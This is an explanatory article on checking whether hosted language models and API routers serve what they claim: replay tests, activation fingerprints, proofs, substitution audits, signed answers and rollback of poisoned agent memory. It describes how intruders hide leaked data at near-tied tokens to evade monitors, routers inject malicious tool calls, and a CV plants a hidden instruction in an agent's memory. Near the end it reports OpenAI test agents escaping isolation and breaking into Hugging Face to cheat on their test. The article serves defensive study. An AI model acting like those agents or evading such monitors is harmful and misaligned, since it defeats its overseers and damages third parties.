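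An operator can remove the noise with software that always adds numbers in the same order, however many requests are in progress. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab published such software in 2025 and found that an early version took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests that ordinary software answered in 26. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the outputs are identical only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. The verifier therefore needs the same type of chip as the provider, and a provider that uses several types needs a matching verifier for each. Most verification methods instead accept some noise and try to distinguish it from tampering.

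### Replay with a shared seed

After the first different token, an answer and its replay continue different texts, so comparing the rest is pointless. The verifier avoids this by giving the trusted copy the prompt together with the server's whole answer. At each position, it then checks which token the copy would have chosen next, given the server's text up to that point. The procedure is as follows:

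1. The service logs every prompt and answer, along with the model version, the settings and the sampling seed.
2. The verifier picks answers at random, in a way the server cannot predict.
3. The trusted copy reads each prompt and answer in one pass and produces a score ℓ for every possible token at every position.
4. The verifier regenerates the sampler's random numbers *g* from the seed and works out the token that the server should have sent:

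 prescribed token = the *i* for which ℓ*ᵢ* / *T* + *gᵢ* is largest

5. The verifier records where the server's token differs and how clear the choice was.

The formula is the sampler's own rule divided by the temperature *T*, and dividing by *T* does not change the winner. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a model can often read text three to five times as fast as it writes. Replaying 1% of a service's answers would then take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing power the service uses to write all its answers.

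The seed leaves the server almost no choice of tokens. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates.

A mismatch is stronger evidence when the margin, the gap between the two highest totals, is larger. In the recruiter's example, "unsuitable" won with 3.4 against 3.2 for "suitable", a margin of 0.2. A rounding error of 0.01 could not have reversed that result, but it could have if the totals had been 3.400 and 3.395. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured how often tokens from honest servers differed from the replay. The rate was roughly 10% to 40% where the margin was below about 0.04, and under 0.1% where it was above about 2.2.

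An intruder who reverses the model's verdict on a clearly unsuitable applicant therefore leaves strong evidence, whereas reversing only verdicts that were almost tied leaves differences that look like rounding. Replay can't rule out tampering with these close calls, but it limits the intruder to them, and the random numbers determine which applicants' verdicts are close.

### What Token-DiFR detects

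Karvonen and colleagues turned the comparison into a score called Token-DiFR. For each token the server sent, they subtract its total from the highest total. The result is zero if the tokens match and grows with the discrepancy. They cap extreme values, average the scores over a batch of tokens and compare the average with those from honest servers.

They tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with honest runs on different chips and with runs in which they had deliberately changed one setting. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random batch from a changed server scores higher than a random batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

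| Change to the server | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cached intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The test detects 4-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. If the verifier tolerates false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches, the score is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 at 1,000 tokens, about the length of a few long answers.

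The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs varied more, having come from different chips. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough. A simpler measure, the average improbability of the tokens, also detected the change and needs no seed, but a dishonest provider can easily evade it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit Llama model until its average matched the original model's. The simpler measure then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution. A verifier can calculate both measures from the same pass with almost no extra computation.

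Averages can also hide rare faults. In one simulated bug, the sampler chose 1% of tokens by picking at random between the two most likely options, ignoring how likely each was. The average score did not reveal this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a version that counted only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

The verifier also has to decide which software honest providers may use. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same Qwen weights in Hugging Face's software, the differences were as large as those from rounding the cache to 8 bits. Accepting that software means the verifier can no longer reliably detect the rounding, but rejecting it means flagging providers who use it in good faith. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the software from their main results.

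Customers of openly available models can already use a version of this check without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the sampler always take the top token instead of using random numbers. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to that of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version that it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference, so a larger difference does not necessarily mean a worse model.

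A provider could cheat this test by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. Checking ordinary traffic requires a provider that accepts a seed with each request and uses a known sampling program. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, already supports this. Many services speed up answers with a small draft model, whose suggestions the main model accepts or rejects. Replay then requires a record of those decisions. Karvonen and colleagues describe how this kind of replay could work but have not tested it.

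### Fingerprints of internal activity

A token reveals little about the calculation behind it, since a slightly damaged model still picks the right token most of the time. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares the model's activations instead. The server and the verifier both multiply the list of activations *a*, which has 4,096 or more numbers, by the same random table *P*. This gives a short fingerprint:

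*f* = *Pa*

The server sends its fingerprint with the answer. The verifier computes its own and measures the distance between the two. Random tables of this kind roughly preserve distances, so the verifier can tell from a few numbers whether the full lists were close. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed 300. Activation-DiFR needed 8 to 16 tokens to detect the 8-bit cache.

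An older method, TOPLOC, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. It needs more data than Activation-DiFR for the same accuracy. To detect the 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 when both sides used the same chips. With different chips, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

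Neither method needs a shared seed, but both show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. An intruder could change the recruiter's answer from "unsuitable" to "suitable", run the genuine model over the altered answer and send a valid fingerprint. Fingerprints are more useful against a provider that wants to save money with a cheaper model, because the provider would still have to run the expensive model to produce valid ones.

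### Weights hidden in answers

An intruder who leaks the weights through the choice of words also has to depart from the prescribed tokens. Rinberg and colleagues used this to limit the leak. For each position, their verifier estimates which tokens an honest server might have sent, allowing for rounding. If it would accept *k* tokens, the choice between them can carry at most

log₂ *k* bits.

A position with one acceptable token can carry no hidden data, and a position with two can carry one bit. Adding this up over all positions gives a ceiling for any method of hiding data in the tokens, known or unknown. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was below 0.5% of the roughly 16 bits that an unrestricted token can carry, or about 0.08 bits per token. Sending hidden data would therefore be more than 200 times slower than with unrestricted tokens.

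The comparison overstates how much replay helps, because an intruder who used tokens without restriction would produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch. An intruder who kept the text readable would already have to leak more slowly, so replay would slow them down by less than 200 times.

The paper also gives two different false-alarm rates for this result: below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract, and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The rate is per token, so if false alarms are independent, a rate of 1% would flag about 95% of honest 300-token answers, while a rate of 0.01% would flag about 3%.

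Even the lower rate is too high for an alarm that reacts to a single token. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine flagged tokens into an alarm, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised the alarm at the first token that was both very unlikely under the seed and outside the model's top few choices. The alarm went off in 98.4% to 100% of honest streams of 250 responses. The 98.4% figure, for Llama-3.2-3B, is about what one would expect if four of the 250 test responses contained such a token, which is about one token in 13,000 (0.008%).

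The same alarm completely missed an intruder who did not know the seed. That intruder used only tokens that the model ranked highly, so none met both conditions.

### A test that can run indefinitely

A monitor that checks every response gets a new chance to raise a false alarm each time, so ordinary statistical tests, designed for a single look at the data, go wrong sooner or later. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer a test that works like a bet against the server's honesty. It first defines an event, which is a response with at least one mismatch above a chosen margin. From trusted traffic, the verifier estimates an upper limit *q* on how often honest responses contain an event. The evidence starts at 1, and after each response the verifier multiplies it by

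1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if there was an event and 0 if there was not, and *λ* is the size of the bet.

Suppose *q* is 0.02 and *λ* is 5. An event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 5 × 0.98 = 5.9, and a quiet response multiplies it by 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9. If the server is honest and events occur in 2% of responses, the average factor is

0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1,

so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, no matter how long they play. An alarm at 200 therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the monitor runs for years.

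Four events in 12 responses give 5.9⁴ × 0.9⁸ ≈ 522, which is above the alarm level, but three give only 5.9³ × 0.9⁹ ≈ 80. An honest server with this event rate would produce four or more events in about one in every 14,000 sets of 12 responses.

The actual monitor averages seven such tests, each with a different margin, so one test would have to reach 1,400 to set off the alarm by itself. The monitor also chooses the size of each bet from earlier responses and allows another 0.5% for errors in estimating *q*, which brings the limit on false alarms to 1%. Estimating *q* takes a lot of honest traffic. The study used 125 responses, and its formula would put *q* at about 5.6% even if none of them contained an event. Lowering the estimate to 2% would take about 359 responses without an event.

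The monitor detected the intruder who lacked the seed in all 1,000 simulated streams for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It raised no false alarms in the matching honest streams. But the streams in each set were reshuffles of the same 250 responses, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be.

An intruder who knows the seed can see which choices are nearly tied and hide data only there. On Llama-3.2-3B, the monitor caught this intruder in every stream at 0.036 bits per token, in 46% of streams at 0.018 and in none at 0.007. On OLMoE, it caught the intruder in only 1.7% of streams even at 0.046 bits per token, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none at 0.030. These two models produce more mismatches at wide margins even without tampering, which makes the intruder harder to detect. An intruder could still steal a key at these low rates.

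The limit on false alarms holds only while users send similar prompts and the operator keeps the same model and software, so every update requires a new estimate of *q*. If the intruder is already active when *q* is estimated, the monitor will treat the leak as normal. The seed also needs protection, because someone who can choose it can select among several genuine answers and so send a message without causing a mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume that a trusted generator sets the seeds and that a tamper-evident log records every prompt and answer.

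### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Replay requires a copy of the weights, which the owner of a secret model will not hand over. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that copy. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove mathematically that it calculated an answer with those weights.

The obstacle to full proofs is computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Proofs have since become faster, but *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) still puts full proofs for large language models at minutes of computing per request.

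Baser and colleagues reduce the computation needed by checking only some of the model's layers. The server commits to its activations and later opens only the layers that the verifier asks about. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the server's time, and checking took the verifier 0.12% of the time that running the model would. The method concentrates on the layers that affect the output most, so tampering with other layers is more likely to go undetected.

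Providers can also reduce the work by proving only some of their answers. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer and demands proofs only after the answers have arrived. The provider proves how far its scores were from those of an ideal calculation without rounding, so numerical noise doesn't count against an honest provider. The scheme reduced the number of requests the server could handle by about 1%.

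In an example from Guo and colleagues, a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and checking one of those requests has only a 1% chance of exposing the cheating. The auditor needs about 3,000 proofs for a 95% chance of catching the provider. If a proof took five minutes, that would be 250 hours of machine time, which is little for a service with billions of requests a day. But if an intruder altered one answer in 10,000, the auditor would need about three million proofs, or 28 years on one machine. The scheme therefore defends against cheating for profit but not against targeted tampering. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests.

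Proofs can also reveal overbilling, which tests of the output text cannot. Some companies charge for a model's hidden reasoning tokens, which customers cannot see and therefore cannot count.

### Tests for customers without the seed

Most customers get neither a seed nor a proof. They can only collect answers and look for statistical signs of a different model. A switch is fairly easy to detect if the provider replaces the model for every request, and much harder if it does so for one request in ten.

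Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced, collects answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. A related method, the rank-based uniformity test, compares each answer with about 100 answers from the trusted copy. *API-TAIL* tested adapted versions of both on 200 requests, with a cheaper model answering 10% of them. Neither detected the substitution. Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and standing instructions, and a test that tolerates all of these differences has little power to detect a few answers from another model.

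The method that *API-TAIL* proposes also needs the weights of the claimed model, but no seed. It measures how surprising each answer is to that model, where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's unusual settings tend to shift *z* for all answers, while a substitute model produces some individual answers with an unusually high *z*. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature in the formula until the average *z* is close to zero, then counts the answers with *z* above 3. The provider fails if there are more of these than an honest provider's settings would produce.

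With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform. Under ordinary user settings, the method never detected it at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

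Access to the seed would make this much easier. Even a single answer of a few hundred tokens from another model would probably fail a seeded replay, since even a 4-bit copy of the right model is detectable at that length. If so, replaying 29 randomly chosen answers would give a 95% chance of detecting substitution when 10% of answers come from another model.

Customers of secret models have only the text. IRIS, a method by Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks the service for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. The auditor trains a classifier on samples from a trusted service and from likely substitutes, and then counts how many of the suspect's answers look odd for the claimed model. This also gives an estimate of the share of requests that went to a substitute:

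share = (observed rate − honest rate) / (substitute's rate − honest rate)

If 5% of honest answers look odd, 65% of the substitute's do, and the auditor observes 23%, the estimated share of answers from the substitute is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05), or 30%. IRIS detected substitution at this level 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms, for pairs of models whose typical answers differed enough. But in a live audit, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were supposed to be serving the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these flags to differences in rounding and software, so a flag does not prove that a provider has switched models.

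Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use an even simpler fingerprint. They repeatedly ask a service to pick from a short list, such as letters or colours, and compare how often it makes each choice with how often a trusted service does. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It had high detection rates across 240 combinations of claimed and substitute model when the substitute answered every request. The test is designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate, so an honest provider tested every month has a 46% chance of failing at least once a year. A changed system prompt or setting can also make an honest service fail. A customer should repeat a failed test and ask the provider about its settings before accusing it of substitution.

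A model's developer can also publish a test for the companies that serve it. Moonshot AI's vendor verifier compares how different providers' copies of its Kimi K2 model use tools. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some providers reached only 61% to 72% similarity with the reference. The test is coarse, but it measures tool use, which directly affects anyone who runs an agent on the model.

Dishonest providers can prepare for these tests. A request for a random colour is as easy to recognise as a well-known test question, and Miao and colleagues warn that a provider could use the genuine model only for such requests. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. The prompts in *API-TAIL* are ordinary conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems, which are harder to recognise as tests.

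A cooperative provider can make it easier for customers to check which model they are using. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose hiding a statistical mark in the reasoning summary that a model shows to users. An outside auditor holds the key and can check the mark from the text alone. But the mark does not show which model wrote the answer, because a provider could generate the summary with the claimed model and the answer with another.

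### Choosing a check

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded replay (Token-DiFR) | Weights, seed, sampling program | One reading pass per checked answer | Rounded weights, wrong settings, altered tokens, probably partial substitution | Changes at near-ties |
| Activation fingerprints | Weights, data from the provider | One reading pass, up to 64 bytes per token in tests | Rounded weights within a few tokens | Text that the model did not choose |
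| Full zero-knowledge proof | Provider's cooperation | Minutes or more per request | Any departure from the committed calculation | Faults in the committed model |
| Sampled proofs (IMMACULATE) | Provider's cooperation | About 1% of server capacity | Substitution and overbilling on 10% of requests or more | Rare or targeted changes |
| *API-TAIL* | Weights | Under $0.16 and 2–8 GPU minutes | Most substitution at 10% | Some closely related models |
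| Model equality testing | Samples from a trusted copy | Several answers per prompt | Full substitution | 10% substitution, in the test above |
| IRIS | Trusted service, samples of likely substitutes | Number of requests set by a pilot | Many cases of 30% substitution | Models with similar habits |
| Choice fingerprints | Trusted service | 250 requests, under $0.05 | Full substitution | Providers that recognise the test |
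| Kimi's vendor verifier | Developer's reference results | A set of tool-use requests | Large differences in tool use | Subtle changes |

If the recruiter uses an openly available model, the best choice is to use a provider that accepts seeds and have an auditor replay a random sample of the scores. Thirty replays are enough to catch a provider that cheats on a tenth of requests, but they could easily miss an intruder who targets a few applicants. The recruiter can also have every close or surprising decision replayed, since replaying one CV takes little computing power. The recruiter should supply the prompts from their own records. If the auditor takes them from the server's log, a CV that a router altered on the way to the server will pass the replay, because the model did give that score to the altered text.

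## Checking the route between the model and the user

A router can alter a CV on its way to the model, or change only the score on its way back. Encryption doesn't prevent either change. The recruiter's program opens an encrypted connection to the router, which decrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. Both connections are secure, but the router can read and rewrite everything it passes between them. It has this access without breaking in because the recruiter set the program to send requests to its address.

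People use routers because one account gives them access to many models, often at lower prices or in countries that the provider does not serve. Routers can form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from a wholesaler, and the wholesaler uses OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company running the model. The developer knows only the reseller, but any of the companies in between could change the answer.

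### An altered command

The harm is greatest when a program acts on the answer without a person reading it. A coding agent's model sends it tool calls, which are structured instructions to run a command or edit a file. Suppose one call is to run "pip install requests", which installs a popular Python package. The router changes "requests" to "reqeusts", the name of a package that an attacker has registered. The agent installs it, and the attacker's code runs with the developer's permissions. Allowing downloads only from the official package site does not prevent this, because both packages are on that site.

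Luo, Zhang and colleagues built an attack that is harder to notice (*Rewriting the Response Path*, 2026). Their router changes one field of the model's answer so that the code contains a security flaw but still works. It then sends the altered draft back to the same model, at the user's expense, to rewrite the explanation to match the new code. The developer sees passing tests and an explanation in the model's usual style. In bug fixes for Django, a widely used web framework, the altered code passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases. In a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted flaw.

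### How many routers do this

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to Crosley, they opened an account with each router, connected an isolated coding agent and gave it programming and command-line tasks. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected connections, file changes and processes. They also let the routers see decoy passwords for Amazon's cloud service and the key to a small cryptocurrency wallet.

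| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of the decoy cloud passwords | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine routers therefore injected malicious code, and 18 abused credentials, counting the last two rows together. Both figures are minimums. One router did nothing malicious for its first 50 requests. Another attacked only agents that ran commands without asking, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have attacked only under conditions that the tests never met, and the tests would not have detected a thief who saved a password for later.

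The sample cannot show whether paying for a router makes it safer. One of the 28 paid routers was bad, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study did not cover routers that companies run for their own staff.

An organisation that runs its own router doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but it does have to keep the software secure. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the most popular open-source router. A separate flaw in LiteLLM, which its developers fixed in August, let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

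### What coding agents do with altered answers

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether agents would notice malicious tool calls inserted by a router. They wrote 400 such calls and had the router insert one per run while an agent worked on one of three real software bugs. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode did not block any of them, and changing the model behind Claude Code made no difference. The agents' success at the original tasks fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a developer who looked at the results might see nothing wrong.

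More cautious settings did not help either. Claude Code's planning mode forbids changes only by instructing the model, so the agent still ran a call that the router inserted after the model had answered. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but that request went through the same router. Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so their results do not show whether a person would have let the calls through.

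Two extra defences were then tested on Claude Code. A list of permitted websites and packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. A separate reviewing model, which the agent reached directly rather than through the router, stopped 39% to 64%. Both also blocked legitimate work, which made up 9% to 53% of everything they stopped.

Liu and colleagues got a much better result from a similar list, which blocked every attack in their own benchmark, probably because those attacks all fetched something from an unlisted site or installed an unlisted package. Many of the attacks that Fu and colleagues used, such as adding a bug to a local file, did neither. The list failed every time in a test where the attacker knew about it and used a permitted site.

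### What ordinary routers deliver

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) covered 20 commercial routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The study found no injected code in 3,332 answers to harmless programming and setup questions. This is compatible with the earlier count, because if 9 in 428 routers inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time. The questions also involved no passwords, long conversations or running agents, and some malicious routers act only under those conditions.

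Five routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. In one case the official count was 36 and two routers reported 4,416. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions that the router added to the prompt, or the router could have overstated the count. Account balances at one of the five confirmed that customers paid for the extra tokens. Anyone with an official account can easily compare token counts, and a surplus would give the recruiter reason to suspect that someone had added instructions about how to score applicants.

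Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. An agent should therefore enforce such limits itself. On factual and reasoning questions, answers from seven of the ten cheaper routers and two of the ten others differed in accuracy from the official ones. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). A substitute model could lower accuracy, but so could changed instructions.

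Passing one test is also weak evidence that a router will pass again a month later. A router that matched the official accuracy of GPT-6 Astra in the first round was 25 percentage points below it in the second, 11 to 18 days later. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | Who has to adopt it | Added delay | What it leaves open |
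|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | User | None | Faults at the provider |
| Answers signed by the provider (sign-c) | Provider and user | 0.0167% of response time | Text outside the signed fields |
| Signed records of changes (AEX) | Provider, user and every router that makes changes | 0.5–1.5 ms to check, in a simulation | Whether a permitted change was right |
| Router inside a TEE (AEGIS) | Router operator and user | 5.7 ms for a small request | Message sizes and timing, attacks on the hardware |

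Connecting directly to the model's provider is the simplest remedy and the only one most users can adopt today. Users who do this lose the single account, the lower price and the automatic switch to another provider when one fails. Some cannot do it because the provider does not serve their country.

The provider can sign each answer before it reaches the router, and the user's software can check the signature before acting on the answer. Signing the whole message would cause false alarms, because honest routers often rearrange its format. In sign-c, the scheme that Luo and colleagues propose, the provider signs only the fields that an agent acts on, after converting them to a standard form. The user's software also keeps a record of which routes should carry signatures, so a router cannot avoid the check by removing them. In tests on a real router program, sign-c rejected every answer that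 had been tampered with and none that had not. It would add less than two milliseconds to an answer that takes ten seconds.

A recruiter using sign-c would need the score in a structured field, because the signature does not cover ordinary prose. The user's software also signs the request, since otherwise a router could alter the CV and deliver a validly signed score for the altered version. Signing does not hide passwords or private text from the router, but sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the message body.

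Some changes on the way are legitimate. The recruiter may want a router to remove applicants' phone numbers from answers, and a simple signature would then fail. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a record of permitted changes:

1. The recruiter's program sends the request with a random number and asks for a signed record.
2. The provider signs the hashes of the request and its original answer.
3. The router removes the phone number and signs a receipt that links the hash of the old answer to the hash of the new one.
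4. The program checks every signature, confirms that it trusts each signer, and checks that the receipts lead from the provider's answer to the one it received.

For an answer that arrives in pieces, AEX combines the hashes in order:

*cᵢ* = hash(*cᵢ*₋₁, hash(*i*, piece *i*))

The first value, *c*₀, comes from the request, and the last piece carries a signature over the final value. If a router cuts off an answer after "The applicant is suitable" to hide "only if she obtains a licence", the final signature is missing or does not match.

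The program doesn't receive the original answer, so it cannot check what the router changed. A router with permission to remove phone numbers could turn "unsuitable" into "suitable" and sign a valid receipt. The receipt would still identify who made the change, and if the provider had kept the original, an investigator could compare it with the altered answer. Guan measured the checking time on a single machine with a simulated provider, so the delay in a real service is unknown.

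The last remedy requires nothing from the provider. In AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues built, the part of the router that handles readable text runs inside a TEE, and the user's software checks the attestation report before it sends anything. The operator can still choose accounts and send bills but cannot read or change the messages. AEGIS blocked all the router attacks that Liu and colleagues had described. It adds 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary version of the same router. A 4 MB request, such as one with images, takes 183 milliseconds longer.

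The protected part is only 851 lines of code, which makes it practical to review. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the design assumes that nobody has broken the hardware's protection.

As of late 2026, no major provider appears to sign its answers. In April, Liu and colleagues knew of none that did. Flores (2026), in the August draft standard *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register*, still describes model responses as "unattributed text", and in November Wu and colleagues noted that the ordinary router interfaces they tested did not support signatures. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* says that Anthropic signs its models' extended reasoning but not their text or tool calls, and that OpenAI does not sign its responses. EigenLabs,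 a smaller provider, states in *Verify Signature* that it signs every response together with the model's name and the prompt. Until the large providers do the same, users who need a router can only choose an operator they have good reason to trust, keep passwords out of the conversation, and require a person to approve risky commands.

### Poisoned memories and documents

A safe route does not protect against false text already in the agent's own storage, such as its saved notes or the documents it searches. Suppose a CV contains a hidden instruction to remember that the company no longer requires a licence. The recruiter's agent saves this as a note, and a week later, when the attacker has gone, the note raises the scores of other applicants. Replaying the scoring would not reveal the problem, because the note is part of the input and the scores would match.

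Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found that this delay between planting and effect is common. Checking hashes would not reveal the false note, because the agent itself wrote it and had permission to do so. The owner needs to know where each entry came from, and can find and remove the bad ones as follows:

1. For every note or document, record its source, the time, the session, and everything the model had in front of it when it wrote the entry. Ordinary software should keep this record, because a misled model may misreport its sources.
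2. When a document turns out to be hostile, find every session that read it and mark everything the agent wrote later in those sessions. If nobody knows which document was hostile, start with all text from outsiders.
3. Mark every entry that the agent wrote with a marked entry in front of it, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
4. Restore a copy of the storage from before the first marked entry, then add back the later entries that have no mark.
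5. Repeat any decision for which the agent used a marked entry.

The third step can mark far too much. Suppose 1% of an agent's notes are suspect, and it writes each new note after reading five random earlier ones. The share of new notes with at least one suspect source is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

If the agent then writes a second set of notes from the first, and a third from the second, the shares rise to 22% and 72%. Most of these notes are probably harmless, but the owner cannot tell from the record which ones are. The owner can slow the spread by giving the agent fewer notes at a time and by having it read outside documents in separate sessions that cannot write to its permanent memory.

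This procedure is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources, of which only 12 were mainly about poisoned memories or document collections. Across all types of attack, the sources linked a safeguard to an attack 660 times but had tested only 278 of these links (42%), and strong protection was uncommon. An owner should therefore practise a rollback with a planted false note before relying on rollback.

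### Answers passed on to others

People copy answers into emails and reports, whose readers have no access to the model, the router or the logs. Two kinds of marks can accompany the content and provide some evidence of its origin.

Content credentials are signed records, attached to a file, of who or what made it and how it was edited. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Guan points out that the standard covers the history of media files, not exchanges with a model. Altering the file without the signer's key invalidates the record, but removing the record is easy. Screenshots and text pasted into an email don't include it, so a missing record is not evidence of tampering. A forger can also sign a false record with their own key, or photograph a fake image on a screen with a camera that signs its pictures. As with signed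 models, the reader has to decide whose signature to trust.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it survives copying. In a common method for text, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each token, and makes the model slightly prefer one half. Anyone with the key can count how many of a text's *n* tokens come from the preferred halves. If the count is *g*, the strength of the evidence is

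*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4).

A text of 200 tokens with 130 from the preferred halves has a *z* of about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would score as high. If someone rewords the text so that only half the tokens still carry the pattern, the expected count falls to 115 and *z* to 2.1, which about 2% of unmarked texts would reach. A forger who collects enough marked answers may be able to learn which words the marking makes more likely and write new text with the same pattern.

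A watermark is also poor evidence that nobody changed the answer. Replacing "unsuitable" with "suitable" in the 200-token text changes the count by only one or two tokens, so the detector would still attribute the altered verdict to the model.

A provider's signature would be better evidence of the exact words. In *Feature request*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum asks for signed answers, or for links to copies on OpenAI's website. The signed data must mark where the prompt ends and the answer begins. EigenLabs joins the two without a separator, so someone passing on an answer could move its opening words to the end of the prompt without invalidating the signature. The user who wrote the prompt would notice, but a reader who received both from the person who moved the words would not.

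## Deciding what to trust after an intrusion

After an organisation discovers an intrusion, it has to decide which files, settings and past answers it can still trust. Hugging Face faced this problem in July 2026. The intruders were AI agents from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat on the test.

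The agents got into Hugging Face through the servers that process datasets uploaded to its hub. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of servers managed together. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists permission to change source code among the access they obtained.

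### The procedure

An organisation in this position can work through the following steps:

1. Preserve the logs. Copy them, along with the disks of affected machines, to storage the intruder cannot reach.
2. Revoke credentials. Cancel every password, key and token the intruder could have read, including keys that can issue new ones.
3. List what the intruder could write to. Work from the permissions they held, because the logs may not show everything they did.
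4. Compare each item with a record the intruder could not reach, such as a hash or signature stored elsewhere before the intrusion.
5. Rebuild whatever the comparison cannot clear, from copies older than the intrusion.
6. Re-check past outputs from the period when the systems may have been altered.
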